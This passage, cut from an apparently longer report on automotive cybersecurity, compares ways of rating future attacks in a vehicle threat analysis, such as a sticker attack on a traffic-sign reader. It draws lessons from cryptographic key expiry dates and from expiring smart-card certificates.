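| Transfer attack that needs no inside information | Knowledge from 3 to 0 | 24 | Low |
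| Better method that an expert can adapt within a month | Time from 17 to 4 | 14 | Medium |
| Released code that a proficient attacker can use within a week | Time from 17 to 1, expertise from 6 to 3 | 8 | High |
| All three | All of the above | 5 | High |

The lane-keeping attack by ud din and Ahmed is an example of a foreseeable advance. The attacker passively records traffic on the car's internal network and uses it to work out which false measurements will look normal, so they do not need to know the vehicle's dynamics or the settings of its detectors. A team that had given points for such knowledge could have asked beforehand what would happen if attackers no longer needed it.

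No one can estimate the time, skill or equipment needed for a class of attack that no one has thought of, so any points a team assigned to it would be arbitrary. For example, an engineer who assessed an image-recognition network in 2012 could not have listed adversarial examples against deep networks, because researchers first described them the following year.

The team can still limit the harm from an attack that does not exist yet. Requiring the driver to confirm before the car speeds up works whether the car misread the speed limit because of a sticker, a projector or a method nobody has invented.

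### Rating only what attackers can do today

The standard gives some support to rating only attacks that already exist. ISO/SAE (2021) say one of its aims is to enable engineers to "keep up with" evolving attack methods, which does not require them to predict any. This approach is also practical because the team can give a reason for each score and a colleague can check it.

Rating only existing attacks delays the response to new ones. Suppose monitoring finds the paper on the improved sticker attack two weeks after publication, and the supplier takes another three weeks to test it. If the update then takes six months to develop and approve, and 30% of owners still haven't installed it six months after its release, those owners' cars are exposed for more than 13 months after publication. A fallback mode that the manufacturer can switch on remotely would cut this to about five weeks.

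But someone has to build that fallback mode before the car goes on sale. At launch the attack has a risk value of 2, and few managers would pay for a fallback against a risk that low. A manufacturer that rates only today's attacks therefore tends to lack the quick response that this approach needs to be safe.

Monitoring also works only if the team can learn what changed. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. That is probably responsible, but a team that received a similar warning about vision models would know that some of its ratings might be wrong without knowing which scores to change.

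General warnings cause much the same problem. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated company network on their own, although the designers had planted no route into it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A vehicle team could respond by checking every elapsed-time estimate, but a network break-in is not evidence about how long a sticker attack takes to develop, so the team might leave that attack's score unchanged.

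### Rating for a follower from the start

Breier and Hou's method for hardware attacks is stricter. If someone has published an attack, the team normally rates its feasibility for an attacker who repeats it. They reason that vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, and in that time procedures, settings and extracted secrets reach other attackers.

Under this method, the team uses the follower's scores described earlier as defaults when no one has published an attack on the component. A voltage glitch, for example, gets a default of 8. Once the team has the required evidence of resistance, it replaces the defaults with the scores the evidence supports. The method therefore rates attacks that nobody has yet demonstrated on the product, but only attacks of a known kind.

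Some attack paths do not need evidence. The team first checks whether any attacker it considers could reach the component and whether an easier path does the same damage. It then assesses the impact and whether a successful attack would extend beyond one unit or defeat a check that other protections depend on. A recorded argument is enough if the impact is negligible, or if it is moderate and confined to one unit.

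Breier and Hou applied this to an invented gateway, the unit that connects a car's internal networks, with eight hardware-assisted attack paths. They excluded two before rating the rest. Five of the remaining six had a high feasibility rating, one because a debug port was open and four because no one had evidence of resistance. The sixth, the power-analysis attack mentioned earlier, stayed at very low because of the supplier's evaluation summary.

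The pessimistic ratings prompted a useful design change. Two of the paths, as well as the open port, led to a secret key shared by every vehicle of the type. Proving that the key was safe would have taken two evaluations, so the chosen treatment was to replace it with certificates, which left no secret in the car worth extracting.

This is an example, though, not a trial at a manufacturer. Breier and Hou also checked their method against ten published attacks and found that it would have required evidence for all ten, assuming at least a major impact. All ten attacks had succeeded, so the check could not show how often the method requires expensive tests of components that would have resisted attack anyway. They acknowledge this and leave the question to studies of real TARAs.

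For a sign reader, the team would need its own default values, because the method does not cover sensor spoofing. If the default were the follower's score of 11, the launch rating would be high instead of very low until experts had tried to attack the sign reader and failed for long enough to raise the score to 24. That result would go out of date sooner than a test of a chip's access check, because the experts can only try the methods they know or can invent during the test.

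### Designing to a target with a margin

A manufacturer that decides to reduce a risk has to tell its supplier how strong the protection should be. Targeted attack feasibility (TAF) is the feasibility rating a design should reach once its controls are in place. *Updates on Activities in PWI 8475 CAL/TAF PAS* (Krzeszewski, 2024) describes three levels: TAF 1 means medium feasibility, TAF 2 low and TAF 3 very low. The working group that wrote ISO/SAE 21434 already had the idea but ran out of time to develop it.

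In *Overview of PAS 8475*, Lightman gives the example of a customer that buys a component to sit behind a secure gateway. The customer sets TAF 1 for the component's communication pathway and doesn't have to reveal the rest of its design. The supplier can choose how to reach the target.

The concept will appear in ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a publicly available specification (a temporary kind of standard). Its publication date has slipped several times. In December 2024, Krzeszewski expected it in October 2025. A year later, Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected it in the first quarter of 2026. ISO still had it as a draft in July 2026, and Breier and Hou later described it as under publication.

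Even after the specification is published, nobody will have to use TAF, because the working group planned it as an informative annex. The specification is valid for three years and can be extended once for three more. Work on a second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 was due to start in 2026 and take at least three years, so TAF is unlikely to become part of the main standard before 2029.

The definition of TAF also includes no date. At launch, the invented sticker attack had 27 points, so the sign reader already met TAF 3, the most demanding target. Four years later, the attack's feasibility was high. Aiming for a feasibility one level lower than necessary would not have helped, because the improved attack removed 13 points at once.

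A useful margin must consist of points that research is unlikely to remove. After the code release, time and expertise together are worth 4 points. A low rating needs at least 20, so the other three factors would have to supply 16. Putting a sticker on a public road sign involves neither difficult access (10) nor specialized equipment (4), and even both would bring the total to only 18.

No sticker-resistant model is therefore guaranteed to keep a low rating, however good it looks at launch, so the manufacturer has to change what the car does with the sign reader's output. This is compatible with TAF, since Krzeszewski notes that the chosen mitigation could also reduce the impact.

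A manufacturer that uses TAF in a contract should state which attacker it means. "TAF 2 against an expert who starts from nothing" and "TAF 2 against a proficient attacker with released code" are very different requirements. A supplier could meet the first, which is easier, with an untested estimate that the attack would take six months.

The specification also develops cybersecurity assurance levels, which set how thoroughly a company carries out its security work. Lightman explains that these levels should depend on stable factors because risk can change over time. A team could use the levels to allow for future attacks without changing the rating. It would test a component more thoroughly if a failure would be severe, however hard the attack looks today.

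However, the existing example in ISO/SAE 21434 would help little with stickers. It bases the level on the impact and the attack vector, and Breier and Hou point out that it gives physical attacks the lowest level for any given impact. A sticker is hard to classify by attack vector because the attacker never touches the car, but a team that called it physical would do the least testing.

### A second rating for the end of service life

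The team could also record both ratings. At launch, it would give the sticker attack 27 points (risk value 2) for the present and perhaps 5 points (risk value 5) for the end of the car's life. The team would use the present rating to decide how urgently to act, and the later one to guide decisions that are hard to reverse, such as the choice of processor.

For some attacks, the two ratings are much closer. In the earlier hardware examples, a stranger who attacks a car's start-up check with an electromagnetic pulse scores 37 as the first attacker and 21 as a follower. If the impact is severe, the risk values are 2 and 3. Today's rating alone makes this attack and the sticker attack look equally unimportant, but the second rating shows that the sticker attack deserves more attention during design.

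The second rating is difficult to date because a car built in 2034 may still be on the road in 2054, and nobody can say how much effort an attack will take by then. The team can avoid the problem by naming a condition instead of a date, for example "once someone has released code that works on similar cameras". The second rating is then much the same as a follower's rating under Breier and Hou's method, kept next to today's rating instead of replacing it.

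Having two ratings also makes it easier for people to pick the one that suits them. A project manager who wants to save money will quote the 2, and a security engineer who wants a bigger budget will quote the 5. To prevent this, the company would have to decide beforehand which rating to use for each decision. UN Regulation No. 155 requires a current risk assessment, so the later rating could not replace today's.

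Nobody seems to have published a trial of paired ratings in vehicle TARAs. The closest thing to an established example comes from cryptography.

### Expiry years in cryptography

Cryptographers measure the strength of a key in bits. At 112 bits of strength, the best known attack takes about 2 to the power of 112 operations. At 128 bits, it takes 65,536 times as many. If computing power for a given price doubled every two years, attackers would need 32 years to make up that difference. Planners can therefore use an assumption about hardware to estimate the year when a key will no longer be strong enough.

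NIST's guidance on key lengths, as reproduced in AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* (2025), in effect rates each strength separately for two periods. For example, a strength of 112 bits is acceptable for protecting data through 2030 and disallowed from 2031.

These dates have moved both earlier and later. The North American Energy Standards Board (NAESB) reproduces a draft in which NIST softened the 2031 deadline for public-key schemes with 112 bits of strength. For digital signatures, NIST would discourage these schemes after 2030 but not disallow them until after 2035. NIST reasoned that users would have to switch during this period anyway to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

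*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, the final report by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), came out on 27 October 2026. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that NIST kept 2035 as the final date, with earlier federal milestones in 2030 and 2031. But the advice for stronger keys is stricter than in the draft, whose table for digital signatures put no restriction on keys with at least 128 bits of strength until 2035. Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026) says the final version discourages the two main older families, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, at every approved key size after 2030.

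Some companies had already chosen earlier dates. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare fast-tracks post-quantum rollout as new research puts encryption on notice* (2026) reports that in April the internet company Cloudflare set a target of 2029, after advances in quantum computing research.

Less than six weeks after NIST's final report, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI brought their switch forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. The weaknesses they had found were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, so a timetable based on faster computers or future quantum machines could not have allowed for them.

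The expiry years were still useful. The post-quantum standards were ready because people had prepared for a different threat, and they rely on different mathematics without the newly found weaknesses. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to change algorithms, rather than faith in any one of them, as the real measure of readiness. The NIST draft by Barker and Barker (2025) probably also makes the agency's dates easier to revise, because it removes the time frames from the general guidance on keys and refers readers to a separate document.

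A vehicle manufacturer can copy cryptography's preparation for future attacks more easily than its dates. A sign reader has no measure of security strength equivalent to 112 bits. Its resistance depends on how quickly an expert can adapt a sticker, which can't be predicted from the price of computing, and there are too few past cases to extrapolate from. There is also no tested replacement ready. A company can swap one encryption algorithm for another without changing the message, but a retrained vision model makes different mistakes on ordinary signs.

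Cryptographers also have a reason to act early that doesn't apply to stickers. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which they could read later if they learn to break the encryption. But a sticker invented in 2032 can't make a car misread a sign it passed in 2027. The manufacturer only has to protect the car once the attack becomes practical, so it can wait if it has a response it can activate quickly.

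### Certificates that expire

Smart-card certifiers limit how long a certificate is valid rather than trying to predict attacks. Under the EU's 2024 rules for its certification scheme, EUCC, a certificate is valid for at most five years unless the national certification authority approves a longer period. If the threats change but the product does not, a laboratory can reassess it, reusing the earlier results that still apply and concentrating on the vulnerability analysis.

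The expiry date means that nobody should rely on the old judgement after five years without checking it, not that the card will resist attackers for that long. UN Regulation No. 155 has a similar-looking three-year limit, but it applies to the certificate for the company's processes, not to any feasibility rating.

A manufacturer could introduce such a limit for its own ratings. Suppose the sticker attack's 24 points, which rest on a six-week failed test, expire after 12 months. Unless someone repeats the test or gives a good reason to extend the rating, the score drops to the follower's default of 11. The team would then have to justify keeping a low feasibility rating, whereas now it needs a reason to change one. A rating could still be outdated for up to a year, but it would not stay outdated for ten years because a search term failed to match.

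A bank can also replace its customers' cards when they expire, but a car stays on the road with the same camera after its rating expires. An expiry date on the rating therefore shows that there is a problem but doesn't fix it.

Independent evaluation is also a poor fit for much of the car industry. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025) lists the usual complaints that it is slow and expensive, is hard to extend to the variety of automotive systems, and requires care in disclosing intellectual property. Machine learning makes the slowness a bigger problem, because if a supplier retrains its model every three months and an evaluation takes six, the certified version is always out of date.

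Companies in a supply chain could still share the cost of evaluating a common part, which is one of the advantages Wooderson lists. Several manufacturers that buy the same camera could pay one laboratory to attack its model each year. But each manufacturer would have to find out for itself how its cars respond when the model misreads a sign.

### Is it worth allowing for future attacks?

Cars last a long time, which gives researchers many chances to improve an attack. If there were, to use an invented figure, a 10% chance each year that someone would publish a workable sticker method, the chance over 15 years would be about 79%. But the manufacturer has to monitor for new attacks during those years anyway, and can change the rating when one appears. A long service life alone is therefore a better argument for good monitoring than for a pessimistic rating at launch.

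The argument is stronger when remedies are slow, because a correct new rating doesn't protect a car that is still waiting for its update. A supporter of today's ratings can reply that the manufacturer should prepare faster remedies instead of changing the rating. That is right in principle, but the manufacturer needs a recorded reason to pay for them, and a risk value of 2 isn't one.

The best argument for anticipating future attacks is that some choices can't be changed later. DiMolfetta reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. In a car, the processor and sensors are such choices. But a manufacturer needs a forecast only for these few decisions. It can leave software thresholds for later, and it has no reason to make every rating in the TARA more pessimistic because of one processor.

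Forecasts are guesses, as critics object, but a team often needs to know only whether the chance of an attack is above a certain level. Suppose a confirmation step costs €500,000 to build in at the design stage and €5 million to add after the cars have been sold. Building it in is cheaper on average if the chance of needing it later is more than 10%. Counting the harm done in the meantime would lower that threshold. The team doesn't have to decide whether the chance is 30% or 60%, because building it in is cheaper either way. Today's rating is also partly a guess, since giving 17 points for time without a test means predicting that no expert will be quicker.

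A more serious problem is that pessimistic ratings may make attacks indistinguishable. If every attack path were rated highly feasible, the risk value would depend only on the impact. Something similar already happens, as ud din and Ahmed found when the standard calculation gave their attack and four conventional ones the same maximum risk value, although detectors caught some far more easily than others. They propose adding the detectors' measured responses to the calculation.

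Breier and Hou answer that a high rating can be lowered once there is evidence. That works for a company with six hardware paths to test, but it may not for one with hundreds of paths and a small test budget. Keeping today's rating alongside the pessimistic one seems better, because the team can still use today's rating to decide what to do first.

The last objection is that money would go to defences against attacks that work only in the laboratory. The road tests described earlier support it, since 28 of the 30 combinations failed on production cars. A manufacturer that had paid for a defence against each of the three attacks would have wasted much of the money. But the other two combinations worked every time, on a car whose maker could have found this out by testing it. Two engineers working for six weeks cost far less than retraining a model and getting it approved, so it makes sense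 to pay for the test first. Measures that limit the harm from any misread sign are also a safer investment than a defence against one kind of sticker.

### What would change in the sign reader

Suppose the manufacturer accepts risk values of up to 3 and has not yet tested its sign reader against stickers. The four approaches lead to different cars:

| Approach | Score at launch | Risk value | Likely decision before sale |
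|---|---|---|---|
| Today's attacks only | 27 | 2 | The car follows the sign without confirmation; the team monitors research |
| Follower, no credit without evidence | 11 | 5 | Test the model for well over a month, or require confirmation before speeding up |
| TAF 2, assuming released code | 5 | 5 | Require confirmation, because no model can reach the target |
| Two ratings | 27 now, 5 later | 2 now, 5 later | Sell the car without active confirmation, but build it in for remote activation |

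With confirmation, the risk value is 3 even after someone releases the code. Breier and Hou write that in their experience companies commonly reduce risks rated 3 or higher. A company with that stricter rule would also need another measure, such as comparing the sign with a map.

TAF without a margin would lead to the same car as rating only today's attacks, because 27 points already meet the target. The follower approach could also lead to that car. If the supplier ran the test at launch and failed to fool the car, the score would be 24 and the risk value 3, and the manufacturer could sell the car without a confirmation step. The manufacturer would then be no better prepared for the improved attack four years later than if it had rated only today's attacks.

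With two ratings, the manufacturer builds the confirmation step but doesn't bother drivers with it until the attack is practical. It then has to secure the remote switch that turns the step on, and retest the dormant function with every update. If the team thinks a workable sticker is likely within a year or two of launch, requiring confirmation from the first day would be simpler.

Most of these differences disappear if the sign reader only displays the speed limit. If the team rates the impact of a wrong display as moderate, the risk value is 1 for a very low feasibility rating and 3 for a high one. This manufacturer accepts both values, so it could sell the same car under any of the four approaches.
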